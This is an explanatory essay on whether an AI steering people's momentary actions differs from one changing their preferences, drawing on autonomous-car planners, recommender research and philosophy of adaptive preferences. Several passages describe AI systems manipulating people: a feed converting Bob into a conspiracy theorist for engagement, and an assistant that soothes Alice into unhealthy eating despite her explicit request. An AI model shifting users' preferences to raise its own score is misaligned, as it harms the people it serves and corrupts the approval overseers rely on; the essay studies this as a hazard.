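# Whether steering a person's momentary actions differs from changing their preferences

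## The driver who brakes and the user whose tastes change

An automated car affects the drivers around it, a social media feed affects its readers, and an AI assistant affects the people who ask it for advice. Influence here means a difference that a system's behaviour makes to what a person does, believes or wants. Measuring it requires a baseline, such as what the person would have done if the system had done nothing.

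A system can influence a person in at least two ways. It can steer her actions by changing her circumstances. When a car edges into a lane, for example, the driver behind it brakes, but her idea of a good trip stays the same. A system can also change a person's preferences, so that he ranks outcomes differently even after the situation that caused the change has ended. A feed that serves more and more of one kind of video may give its user a new taste, which he may keep after he closes the app. Engineers have deliberately built cars that steer other drivers' actions, while researchers who study feeds and assistants mostly treat preference change as a hazard. Whether this difference in attitude is justified depends on mathematics, ethics and evidence about people.

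### A car that plans around other people's reactions

A driving planner is the software that chooses an automated car's movements. Planners have traditionally treated other drivers as moving obstacles, predicting where each one will go and keeping the car out of the way. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, describes how this leaves some cars unable to merge on a highway and others stuck at four-way stops. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, started from the fact that other drivers react. If a car noses into a gap, the driver behind will probably slow down, and a planner that predicts this can make use of it.

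Their planner contains two reward functions, that is, formulas that score outcomes. One, $R_R$, scores outcomes for the car. The other, $R_H$, scores them for the human driver and stands in for what she is trying to achieve. The planner starts from the present positions and speeds, $x_0$, and considers a possible sequence of movements for the car, $u_R$. It works out which sequence of steering and braking, $u_H$, would score highest for the driver if the car went ahead. It then scores the two sequences together by the car's formula, and searches for the movement that comes out best:

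$$u_R^{*} = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x_0,\, u_R,\, u_H^{*}(x_0,u_R)\big), \quad \text{where} \quad u_H^{*}(x_0,u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0,\, u_R,\, u_H)$$

The car optimises its plan by accounting for the driver's best response. Game theorists call this a leader–follower game, in which the car commits to a plan first and the driver responds as best they can, without trying to influence the car in return. The car plans only a short way ahead, carries out the first step and then replans.

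Sadigh's dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), which covers the planner in full, models the driver's reward as a weighted sum of five features: distance from the road's edges, closeness to the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading along the road, and distance from the other car. Sadigh learned the weights from one person's driving in a simulator, using inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the weights that make the recorded behaviour most likely.

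Two behaviours made the planner well known. The first is merging ahead of a driver who will brake. The automated car and a human-driven car start in separate lanes. With a reward function for little more than avoiding collisions and keeping up speed, the automated car does not disturb the other driver. Sadigh and her co-authors then added a term that penalises the square of the human driver's speed. Now the planner moves the car in front of her, because it predicts that she will brake to avoid a collision. The added term is not essential, since Sadigh and colleagues also list merging in front of a driver to reach the car's own goal faster.

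The other behaviour appears at a four-way stop, in a case where the car's reward is higher if the human driver crosses first. The car has no way to wave her through, so it backs up a little. In the planner's model of the driver, this reduces her penalty for being close to the car, which makes crossing her best move. To an observer, the car seems to be offering her the right of way. Nobody programmed that signal; it results from the optimisation. Drivers in a small simulator study tended to respond in the directions the planner predicted.

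The planner cannot alter $R_H$. Sadigh's dissertation also describes a version that estimates the driver's weights during the encounter, for example by nudging towards her lane to see whether she is paying attention. That version, too, assumes that the weights stay fixed whatever the car does. So the claim that the driver's goals stay the same begins as a modelling assumption. It is reasonable for an encounter that lasts a few seconds, but the planner's success is not evidence for it, because the software has no variable that could represent a change of goals.

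### Feeds and assistants that learn from their users' reactions

Anca Dragan, a co-author of the 2016 planner, later co-wrote two papers on systems that can influence people's preferences as well as their momentary actions. The earlier paper is about recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products a user sees. A typical recommender ranks items by predicted engagement, meaning how likely the user is to click, watch or buy. It learns to make these predictions from past clicks and viewing time.

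*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes the cycle. The system shows a list of items, and the user picks one based on his current preferences, which the model represents as a set of numbers used to score every possible item. His internal state, including his preferences, then changes slightly before he sees the next list.

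Engagement metrics don't reflect that update, because a click counts the same whether or not the user's tastes have changed. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still appear to perform well, as long as he stayed engaged.

Preferences can shift under such a system without anyone intending it. A recommender that optimises only for the next click can cause this by accident, since it shows the user what he is likely to click on, and he may come to like it more as he sees more of it. Many platforms have moved towards optimising engagement over a long period, typically with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to raise a cumulative score. This creates an incentive to shift preferences. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, either because more content exists for them or because a strong taste brings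 more clicks than a lukewarm one, so moving a user towards one of those tastes raises the score.

That argument is about what the formula rewards and does not establish how often or how much real users' tastes change. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

Assistants built on language models raise the same difficulty. Developers collect people's judgements of which answers are better, fit a model to predict those judgements, and adjust the assistant so that its answers score well. But a conversation can change the beliefs and wishes behind people's judgements. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an invented example. Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy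 food. But the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training, soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than constant encouragement to eat well. So the assistant soothes her and supports a routine of unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she might have found this outcome horrifying at the outset.

The Alice example is not based on data, but it shows that the assistant's designers need not have wanted her to stop caring about her health. They only had to reward satisfaction and measure it after the assistant had acted.

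### Six words for what a system can change

Writers in this area use the words for what a person wants loosely. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh explains the driver's reward function as the driver's preferences about such things as avoiding collisions. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018) use the same planner to rearrange traffic so that more cars fit on a road, but they describe the same function as the driver's goals and objectives. Comparing the car with the feed requires distinguishing preferences from goals and objectives.

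| Term | The driver | The feed user |
|---|---|---|
| **Action**: what a person does at a given moment | She presses the brake. | He clicks on a video. |
| **Belief**: what a person takes to be true | The car beside her is about to enter her lane. | Most people his age follow a certain diet. |
| **Strategy**: a habitual way of responding to others | She yields to cars that cut in. | He opens whatever the feed puts first. |
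| **Goal**: an outcome a person is trying to bring about | She means to get home safely by six. | He means to catch up on the news. |
| **Preference**: how a person ranks outcomes | She would rather arrive late than drive close behind another car. | He would rather watch cookery than politics. |
| **Reward function**: a formula that scores outcomes and stands in for what someone is trying to achieve | The weighted sum of five features in the 2016 planner. | A score for every item, which the system infers from his clicks. |

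A goal is what a person is trying to achieve, and preferences determine what she will give up to achieve it. A driver can keep the goal of getting home by six but become less willing to tailgate to do it. Her strategy can also change while her goal and preferences stay the same. For example, if she learns that automated cars always back off, she may stop yielding to them.

The reward function differs from the other five because it is the engineer's estimate, made from behaviour, and it can fit the behaviour well while misdescribing the person. It can also treat several things as one. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues groups preferences, beliefs and emotions into a single "cognitive state", since any of them can alter how a person evaluates what a system does. This simplifies the mathematics but hides a distinction that matters in Alice's case. She may now believe that fast food is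 less dangerous than she feared, or she may believe the same as before about the danger but mind it less. A blood test might change her mind in the first case but not in the second.

The driver's beliefs change too. She brakes because she now thinks, correctly, that a car is coming into her lane. Steering an action therefore works by changing what a person believes about the immediate situation, usually to something true, without changing how they rank outcomes.

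### What the difference is supposed to be

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) includes a simulation that illustrates the case for the distinction. A human driver wants to keep her speed. A "selfish" automated car accelerates and merges into the small gap ahead of her, so she has to brake. A courteous one slows down and merges behind her, so she can keep her speed. The simulation expresses her inconvenience as a single quantity, which shrinks as the designers give courtesy more weight in the car's reward function. This is possible because the car's behaviour doesn't change her goal, so both outcomes can be judged by what she wants.

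According to this argument, a driver steered by a car can still judge it by what she already wanted. She meant to keep her speed, the car slowed her down, and a minute later she can make the same complaint she would have made a minute before. When a feed or an assistant changes what a person wants, it also changes the standard by which he will judge it. His later satisfaction is no longer independent evidence that the system served him well, because the system helped to produce it. Such systems learn from engagement and approval, so nothing in the training corrects the error, and the system scores better the more completely it changes his preferences.

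This is a strong argument, but it combines three questions that could have different answers, and the later sections test each of them.

Only actions can be observed in both cases, a press of the brake or a click, although the claim is that the driver's action changes and the user's preference changes. A user who clicks on more cookery videos after a month may have come to like cookery, or the feed may have offered him little else. Carroll and colleagues cannot observe preferences directly either, so they infer them from choices by assuming a rule that links the two. A driver who meets assertive automated cars every day on her way to work may start leaving larger gaps, which is a change of strategy that a simple contrast between actions and preferences leaves out.

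The driver's braking is over in seconds, whereas a preference change, by definition, outlasts the situation that caused it. The general name for a lasting effect on behaviour, belief or preference is carryover. A shallow change is not guaranteed to be brief, or a deep one permanent. A habit of yielding could persist for years in a driver whose goals never change, and a craving that a feed stirs up in the evening may be gone by morning, in which case it was not a preference change at all. If influence is worrying because it persists, a million small merges could matter more than a month of odd recommendations.

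**Can the person still judge the influence by the standards they held before it?** Alice is the hard case because her assistant shaped the preferences by which she now approves of it. But some people can still apply their old standards after their preferences change. A man whose feed has given him a taste for opera can remember being indifferent to it, and may be glad or sorry about the change. Steering can also be hard to judge, for a different reason. The driver in the 2016 merging test sees a car pull in front of her, but not that its reward function contains a term for slowing her down, so she can judge the lost speed but not the purpose behind it. Lazar and colleagues write that a car which optimises its own reward can implicitly "manipulate" what the human driver does. Philosophers dispute what manipulation is, and on some definitions the hidden purpose would matter even though the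 driver's goals never changed.

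## What mathematical models say about the difference

The 2016 driving planner represented what the driver wants with a formula that stayed the same whatever the car did. Comparing a car's merge with a month on a feed requires a model in which the person can change as well as the road. Carroll and colleagues proposed one in 2024, with feeds and assistants in mind. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) approached the problem from driving and robotics. Both models can represent a momentary brake and a lasting change in the person, but they divide the person up differently, and the line between steering and preference change depends on that division.

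### A model in which the person can change

A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of a system that makes a sequence of decisions. At each step the world is in some state and the system takes an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action, and a reward function that never changes scores the move. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

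Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their dynamic-reward model, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

$$M = \langle S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ \mathcal{T},\ R_\theta \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of situations outside the person, such as the positions of two cars or the videos on a screen, and $A$ is the set of actions open to the system. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s,a,s')$, which is the score a person in that state would give the move from situation $s$ to $s'$ through action $a$. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)$ gives the joint probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state.

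In these terms, one action can change $s$, $\theta$, or both. A car that merges and makes another driver brake changes $s$, the positions and speeds of the cars, but not $\theta$. A feed that gives its user a new taste changes $\theta$, so the same video then gets a different score.

To say that a system changed $\theta$, one has to say what $\theta$ would have been without it. The model therefore includes an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the system does nothing at every step. The sequence of cognitive states that the person would pass through under this policy, with its probabilities, is what Carroll and colleagues call the natural reward evolution. Writing $\xi^\theta$ for such a sequence, a policy $\pi$ influences the person's reward function if

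$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^{\theta} \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^{\theta} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Under this definition, a feed has not influenced a user whose interest in opera would have grown at the same pace without it. The definition is narrower than the ordinary sense of influence, since a driver who brakes has not been influenced if her cognitive state stays the same. It is broad in another respect, because it does not require intention. A system rewarded only for behaving as randomly as possible would count as influencing someone if its random behaviour happened to shift their tastes.

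The obvious way for a car to do nothing is to stay in its lane, but a feed has to show something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive choice because a recommender ranking by upvotes would probably show it by default, though they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. The car's baseline can also be disputed, since a human driver might have taken the same gap if the automated car had stayed in its lane. But the possible baselines for the car differ by a second or two of delay, whereas two reasonable baselines for a feed could leave a user with different tastes.

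### Bob and the third step

The central example in the 2024 paper concerns Bob, whose feed can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he is his natural self at the next step. Each Bob scores the feed's two actions differently:

| Who is scoring | The feed does nothing | The feed shows conspiracy theories |
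|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Suppose each moment is scored by the preferences Bob has at that moment. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come close to this rule, because a click reflects what the user wants when clicking. Bob starts as his natural self, so the first push scores −100. By the second step he is a conspiracy theorist, and the next push scores +100.

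| Steps so far | Total if the feed pushes every time | Total if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |

After $n$ steps, pushing has earned $100n - 200$ points and doing nothing has earned $10n$, so pushing is ahead from the third step onwards. A system that counts only two steps leaves Bob alone, and one that counts three or more turns him into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objected the only time he could.

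Now let a single Bob score everything, including the moments when he is the other Bob. Over three steps, natural Bob gives 30 points to a feed that does nothing and −300 to one that always pushes. Influenced Bob gives −300 and +300. Carroll and colleagues call a model normatively ambiguous when no policy is the best one by every reward function the person could come to have:

$$\nexists\, \pi \ \text{ such that } \ \forall\, \theta \in \Theta:\ \ \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

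Here $H$ is the number of steps. Bob's case qualifies because one Bob's highest-ranked policy is the other Bob's lowest-ranked.

The ambiguity is a more robust result than the third step, which adds natural Bob's points to influenced Bob's as if both used the same scale. If influenced Bob's scores are divided by ten, so that he gives −10 and +10, he still wants the feed to push every time, but the pushing feed now totals $10n - 110$, which is always less than $10n$. Carroll and colleagues concede that adding points over time and comparing them between a person's successive selves are both contested. Normative ambiguity does not require adding or comparing points across selves, because it depends only on which policy each Bob would rank first, and rescaling one Bob's points does not change his ranking.

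If natural Bob has understated his objection to becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could raise his penalty for the first push to reflect all the years that follow. To protect him, the penalty would have to exceed $90n - 100$ points, which is 170 points over three steps and 32,750 over 365. But influenced Bob can raise his own scores in response, and natural Bob then has to raise his again. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that it never settles.

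A second example has the same states, actions, transitions and scores as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. Her AI personal trainer can leave her there, which tired Diana scores at +10, or nudge her to exercise, which she scores at −100. Exercise energises her, and energised Diana scores nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100. Many people who want the feed to leave Bob alone will want the trainer to nudge Diana, though others will think it should respect her wish to stay on the sofa. Because the two cases are identical in the model, it can show that a person's earlier and later standards conflict, but the information that makes one of them seem trustworthy has to come from outside it.

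### One driver in four stages

The same test applies to driving, as in this example with invented numbers. Every morning a woman drives past a slip road where an automated car tries to merge into the gap ahead of her. She loses one point for each second of delay and would lose 500 for a scrape, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a scrape is an expected loss of half a point. In the inaction baseline, the automated car stays out of her way and she loses nothing.

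On the first morning the car cuts in without warning. Keeping her speed would mean a one-in-ten chance of a scrape, or 50 points, so she brakes and loses 2 seconds. The influence has left her 2 points worse off, and she would have judged the loss to be the same size the day before or a week later.

After a week she expects the car and eases off before the slip road, losing 1 second instead of the 2 she loses by braking late. Her belief and behaviour have changed, but she still chooses by the formula she started with. The influence now lowers her score by 1 point a morning. It also carries over to a holiday when no automated cars are running. She eases off anyway and loses a second, and her original formula counts that loss too.

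Some weeks later she discovers that the car always backs off if she closes the gap. She used to put the chance of a scrape at one in a hundred, an expected loss of 5 points. She now puts it at one in a thousand, an expected loss of half a point, so blocking beats easing off. Her strategy has changed, but she still weighs delays against scrapes as she did before. If she tries blocking human drivers, who back off less reliably, and the chance of a scrape really is one in a hundred, the same formula gives an expected loss of 5 points, which makes blocking a mistake.

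By spring she has come to enjoy blocking cars, so each blocked car is now worth 3 points to her for its own sake. She does the same things as before and runs the same risk, but there are now two formulas for scoring her morning.

| | What has changed | Points per morning by her original formula | Points per morning by her new formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| She brakes once | The traffic ahead of her | −2 | No new formula |
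| She expects cut-ins | Her belief about the car | −1 | No new formula |
| She blocks the car | Her beliefs and her strategy | −0.5 | No new formula |
| She enjoys blocking | Her preferences | −0.5 | +2.5 |

If the car stays away from her, the score is 0 under both her original reward function and her new one. If it keeps trying for the gap, she loses half a point each morning under the original and gains two and a half under the new one. The best policy for the car depends on which reward function is used, so a single one is no longer enough to evaluate the influence. This could not have happened while she merely expected the car or blocked it, because she had only one reward function then. Carroll and colleagues note that a model with only one reward function is never normatively ambiguous.

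In this model, a change in the reward function is necessary for ambiguity about what the car should do, but not sufficient. If she enjoyed each blocked car only a little, at 0.3 points, a morning of blocking would score −0.2 by her new formula, and staying away would be the better choice under both formulas even though her tastes had changed.

The definition also covers every cognitive state the person could reach under some policy, even if she never does. If a hundred mornings of cut-ins can teach the driver to enjoy blocking, a model that spans those mornings is ambiguous from the first merge, even though she has only noticed a 2-second delay by then. A model of one merge isn't ambiguous, so an engineer can plan a single encounter with a single reward function without making a mistake about that encounter. The same assumption may fail for a fleet of cars that meets the same commuter every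 day.

### One formula for a single merge and for months of merging

Sagheb and colleagues wanted robots that plan for this repetition. They call a robot's policy influential if it gives the robot a higher expected total reward than its initial policy and the person responds with a policy different from her baseline. An accidental change that doesn't benefit the robot is therefore not influence, though it is in the DR-MDP. A change in the person's strategy counts if the robot gains, even if her preferences stay fixed.

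Their model gives the person two hidden layers. The latent strategy, $z$, determines how she responds at present, for instance defensively or aggressively. The other layer, $\phi$, is the rule by which her strategy changes, such as "slow down if the car merges, speed up otherwise". With $a_R$ for the robot's action and $a_H$ for the human's, the model reads:

$$a_H^t = \pi_H(s^t, z^t)$$

$$z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, z^t, \phi^t)$$

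$$\phi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, \phi^t)$$

She acts on the physical situation and her present strategy. The function $g_s$ updates her strategy after each encounter, according to her current rule, and $g_l$ slowly updates the rule itself. Sagheb and colleagues then stack the physical situation, the strategy and the rule into one state, $x = (s, z, \phi)$, and write a single equation for how all of it moves:

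$$x^{t+1} = \big(F(x^t, a_R^t),\ G_S(x^t, a_R^t),\ G_L(x^t, a_R^t)\big)$$

$F$ gives the next physical situation, $G_S$ the next strategy and $G_L$ the next rule. All three functions already include the person's predicted response, so the only choice left is the robot's action. One steering movement by the robot may change the positions of the cars, the driver's current strategy and the rule she follows next month. The robot can measure the physical situation $s$, but it has to infer the strategy $z$ and the rule $\phi$ from the driver's behaviour. It chooses its actions to maximise its own total reward.

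Sagheb and colleagues recover the 2016 planner as a special case by removing $\phi$ and setting $z^{t+1}$ equal to the robot's upcoming movements. The driver's "strategy" is then just a correct forecast of the car's next few moves, to which she responds as well as she can, and nothing about her lasts until the next encounter. If $\phi$ is kept but held constant, the person's strategy can change, but always by the same rule. Sagheb and colleagues place the DR-MDP in this intermediate group, treating the user's changeable reward function as one type of latent strategy.

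A simulated driver in the same paper shows why the extra layer matters. She has a fixed reward function that favours speed and penalises collisions. At first she lets the automated car move and then responds. If it has merged in front of her in more than three of the last six encounters, she begins to move first, and after a collision she goes back to responding. A car that merges in front of her every time therefore succeeds four times before she switches, while one that does so every second time never triggers the switch. A planner without $\phi$ counts each of those early merges as a success and has no incentive to merge less often.

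In this formula, then, making a driver brake and changing the driver differ in degree, according to which parts of $x$ move and how long they take to move back. The formula can treat the two alike partly because it doesn't specify what $z$ represents. Sagheb and colleagues allow $z$ to stand for a person's strategy, her willingness to adapt or her preferences, and a robot that needs only to predict her can ignore which it is. The commuter who blocks to save time and the commuter who enjoys blocking behave identically, so both descriptions give the same forecast for tomorrow morning.

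The two commuters would behave differently if blocking became riskier. Suppose that roadworks raise the chance of a scrape to four in a thousand, so that the expected loss from blocking is 2 points. The commuter who blocks to save time would go back to easing off, which loses only 1 point. The one who enjoys blocking would still gain 1 point from it overall and would carry on. An observer could therefore tell them apart in principle, but only by seeing the conditions change.

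The robot also maximises its own reward. The driver's opinion of the outcome affects the robot's choice only if the designers write her interests into that reward. Normative ambiguity cannot appear in the calculation because it includes no scores from the driver.

### How much of the line the modeller draws

If $z$ can represent either a strategy or a preference, a sceptic may say that the difference between them is only a modelling choice. Whenever behaviour changes, a modeller can write a new reward function, or keep the old one and attribute the change to circumstances. Economists had this argument long before recommender systems existed. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain changes in behaviour through prices and incomes, both broadly understood.

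The phenomenon they had to explain was that people who hear more good music tend to want more of it. Their answer treats the listener as a producer. He does not want hours of listening for their own sake but "music appreciation", $M$, which he makes out of time, $t_m$, and musical skill, $S_m$. Skill at a moment $j$ comes from earlier appreciation and from education, $E$:

$$M_j = M(t_{mj},\, S_{mj}), \qquad S_{mj} = h(M_{j-1}, M_{j-2}, \ldots, E_j)$$

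Listening to music builds skill, which Stigler and Becker call consumption capital. With more of it, each hour of listening yields more appreciation, which lowers the implicit cost, or shadow price, of a unit of appreciation. The listener then consumes more music appreciation, $M$, while his utility function, $U(M, Z)$, where $Z$ is everything else he consumes, stays the same.

The feed user who moves from politics to cookery fits this easily. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an hour of politics gives any viewer 2 units of enjoyment, while an hour of cookery gives 1 unit to a novice and 3 to someone who has watched enough to follow the techniques. The novice watches politics and the practised viewer watches cookery. An observer would infer different tastes from their clicks, yet both want as much enjoyment as an hour can provide.

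Stigler and Becker extend the method to harmful addiction by reversing a sign. Taking heroin produces euphoria but uses up "euphoric capital", so each later unit of euphoria takes more heroin to produce. If the user's demand for euphoria falls little enough in response, he takes more and more heroin to get less and less euphoria, even though his tastes stay constant.

The commuter yields to the same treatment. She always liked holding her place on the road, one might say, and practice has made her good at it. Let $K$ be her skill at blocking, which rises from 0 to 3 over the winter. Then one formula covers everything from the first brake to the enjoyment:

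$$R^{*} = -(\text{seconds lost}) - 500 \times (\text{chance of a scrape}) + K \times (\text{cars blocked})$$

Stigler and Becker write that their thesis that tastes don't change "does not permit of direct proof", and they defend it by how much behaviour it helps to explain. But a modeller who can always add one more hidden form of capital can fit almost any history of choices. This makes preference change hard to prove from behaviour, but it doesn't show that preferences stay the same, since the model could usually fit the choices either way.

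A more modest doubt is about which changes matter, given that preferences do change. Carroll and colleagues cite Dietrich and List's *Where do preferences come from?* (2013) for a distinction between fundamental preferences and derived ones, which rest on deeper preferences. The commuter wants a longer gap ahead of her because she dislikes braking hard and expects to have to, and her dislike of braking hard has not changed. If only changes to fundamental preferences matter, easing off and blocking both count as harmless. Her enjoyment of blocking is less clear, because it could derive from an old wish not to be pushed around. Whether it counts as a fundamental change depends on how far back one traces her preferences.

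*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, which can conflict at once. It cites psychological research in which people often keep a goal and change how they pursue it, which fits the commuter up to the point where she blocks. Her new pleasure would be a short-term want. It might conflict with her idea of herself as a considerate driver, in which case she can still disapprove of the change in her wants because of her identity.

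In practice an engineer cannot directly observe any layer. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function informally as whatever the best available learning technique would return if engineers applied it to that person in her present state. The usual techniques assume that people know the relevant facts and mostly choose what scores well for them, apart from random slips. When that assumption is wrong, people's errors and false beliefs can show up as preferences in the learned function. A weak chess player seems to want to lose, and a person who clicks on clickbait seems to prefer it. An engineer who watches the commuter on the holiday sees her give up a second to leave a gap that benefits nobody. If he assumes that she knows the road is empty of automated cars, he will conclude that she now values open road at a point or more. His measure shows a change in her reward function,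 although only her belief about the traffic has changed.

Carroll and colleagues agree that a change of belief, or a passing state such as having just eaten breakfast, should generally not count as a change of reward function. But they doubt that anyone can reliably tell the difference. They cite earlier work that found it impossible, in general, to recover both a person's biases and her true reward function from her behaviour. Modelling beliefs separately also requires a moral decision. A system might raise its score by making someone's beliefs worse, unless its designers choose to score outcomes as a correctly informed person would.

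The sceptic is largely right on this point. The commuter who blocks can be told apart from the commuter who enjoys it because the invented example stipulates what is in her head. For real drivers and users, this has to be inferred with tools that mix beliefs, moods and tastes. But even if it is hard to tell whether someone's standards have really changed, there is still the question of what to do when they have.

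### Whose evaluation counts

Suppose we grant the sceptic's point about description, and the modeller includes the person's preferences in the state. The new state is $\dot{s} = (s, \theta)$, and one fixed function, $R(\dot{s}_t, a_t, \dot{s}_{t+1})$, scores every step. Carroll and colleagues anticipate this move and argue that it has two readings, neither of which helps. On one reading, the function scores each step by the person's cognitive state at that step, which is the rule that makes converting Bob worthwhile from the third step onwards. On the other, the function leaves open which cognitive state to use for scoring. A step from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$ involves two cognitive states, which may give different scores, so the modeller still faces the original problem.

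Suppose the commuter loses an average of 1 point a morning for 60 mornings of cut-ins before she has enough skill to enjoy blocking. After that she gains 2.5 points a morning, so she makes up the loss in 24 mornings. According to $R^{*}$, the car therefore benefits her by cutting in every morning, provided it does so for more than 84 mornings. She might well have refused this on the first morning. The formula has no term for her refusal, because it treats her later enjoyment as something she always wanted but had not yet learned to produce.

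Stigler and Becker accept a consequence of the same form. They say that a heroin user who accurately foresaw the harm and used heroin anyway would be better off than if someone had prevented him. This evaluation depends on their claim that his tastes are constant. It also depends on accurate foresight, which neither the commuter had when the car first cut in nor Alice, whose assistant soothed her out of worrying about her diet. So even on the economists' own terms, the evaluation does not automatically extend to people who could not foresee what would happen.

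Explaining behaviour without changes of taste therefore does not settle how to judge it. *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* (2009) treats tastes as indispensable to both explanation and moral judgement, in the moral case because acceptable arrangements must compromise between conflicting preferences. When one person's earlier and later preferences conflict, calling the later ones "capital" does not determine what the compromise should be.

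Carroll and colleagues prove that for any rule $U(\xi)$ that scores a whole history $\xi$, including every change in the person along the way, one can build an ordinary Markov decision process with a fixed reward function in which the same policies are best. The construction keeps the entire history in the state and gives no reward until the last step, when the reward is $U(\xi)$. A single formula can therefore score any influence, including the commuter's new enjoyment and Bob's conversion, once somebody has chosen $U$. That choice is easy for the single brake, because the driver has only one standard. The driver who has come to enjoy blocking has two standards, each of which yields its own $U$, and the construction works equally well with either, so it doesn't determine which to use. Carroll and colleagues also compared eight ways of choosing, all of which either permitted undesirable influence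 or were too cautious to be practical.

The DR-MDP also has a gap. Its reward functions score moves from one situation to another, so the commuter can rate being cut up but cannot directly rate becoming someone who enjoys blocking. Carroll and colleagues suggest that reward functions might also score transitions between cognitive states. The commuter's reward function on the first morning could then penalize the change in her preferences, but her reward function the following spring could penalize changing back, and someone would still have to decide which one to rely on.

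## Moral arguments for and against the distinction

Outcomes for the commuter who comes to enjoy blocking automated cars can be judged by her old preferences or her new ones, and the mathematics works equally well with either. Philosophers have argued for decades about how to treat people whose wants change and what makes it wrong to influence someone. Their work supports an argument that changing a person's preferences is worse than steering her actions, but it also supports an argument that leaving her preferences unchanged does very little to excuse the steering.

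### The case that preference change is worse

The case runs as follows:

1. A person can object to an influence only from a standpoint, meaning a set of things she cares about.
2. Steering an action leaves that standpoint in place, so she can still object afterwards. Changing her preferences can remove it.
3. Her approval is good evidence that an influence was acceptable only if the influence did not produce the approval. Preference change can produce it.
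4. A steered action is a single event, whereas a preference guides every later choice to which it is relevant.
5. So if two influences are otherwise alike, the one that changes preferences is worse.

The political theorist Jon Elster gave the best-known account of how a standpoint can disappear, in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title refers to the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that shrink to fit what is available, through a process the person neither chooses nor notices. He was criticizing the form of utilitarianism that judges an arrangement by how far it satisfies people's wants, because this measure registers no loss when people stop wanting what they cannot have.

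The same thing could happen on a feed. Suppose a user rates an evening of political videos at 3 points and an evening of cookery videos at 2, and his feed stops showing politics. For some weeks he is 1 point a night worse off. Then he decides that politics was always tedious and rates it at 1. Cookery is now the evening he rates highest, so the tally no longer shows a loss, although his feed has not changed since it dropped politics.

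Elster distinguished adaptation from learning, and suggested that one sign of the difference is whether the change reverses. Suppose a feed stops showing a user politics and he comes to prefer cookery. If he returns to politics as soon as the feed offers it again, he had only adapted. If he has tried both and still prefers cookery, he has probably learned something about his own taste. But preferences can adapt without anyone manipulating them, as when people adapt to poverty, climate or the size of their town. Adaptive preferences therefore show that contentment can mislead, but not that anyone has done wrong.

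Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who will inherit large estates and means to give them to the peasants. He expects to become more conservative with age, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her to. If he loses his ideals, he wants her to think of him as having ceased to exist.

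*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) gives a milder version of the nobleman's case. Fernando's pension scheme offers to donate a tenth of his pension to effective charities, and he cannot reverse the decision. He wants to accept now, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Many readers will sympathise with the nobleman but hesitate over Fernando, whose older self has a reasonable complaint. A person who loses one standpoint always gains another, so the loss wrongs them only if there was a problem with how it happened or with what replaced it.

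Preferences usually affect more later choices than single actions do, but not because they are preferences. A false belief about vaccines or a habit of yielding also guides many later choices. Steered actions add up too. A million merges that each delay somebody by 2 seconds cause about 23 days of delay in total. A single action can also be irreversible, such as signing a contract or agreeing to an operation.

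### Asking people afterwards

The premise about approval matters most in practice, because many designers and officials judge an influence by whether people end up glad of it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein coined the word "nudge" for any feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes what people do without forbidding options or significantly changing their economic incentives. They considered a nudge justified if it left people better off "as judged by themselves".

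Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, admits that this test is ambiguous. Some nudges help people who already know what they want, either by showing them how to get it or by making up for a lack of self-control. In the remaining cases, the person would be content with the result of either of two nudges, or the nudge itself shapes the preferences by which the person judges it afterwards. Bob, whose feed turns him into a conspiracy theorist who is glad to be one, falls into this last group. The braking driver doesn't, since she knew beforehand that she wanted to keep her speed.

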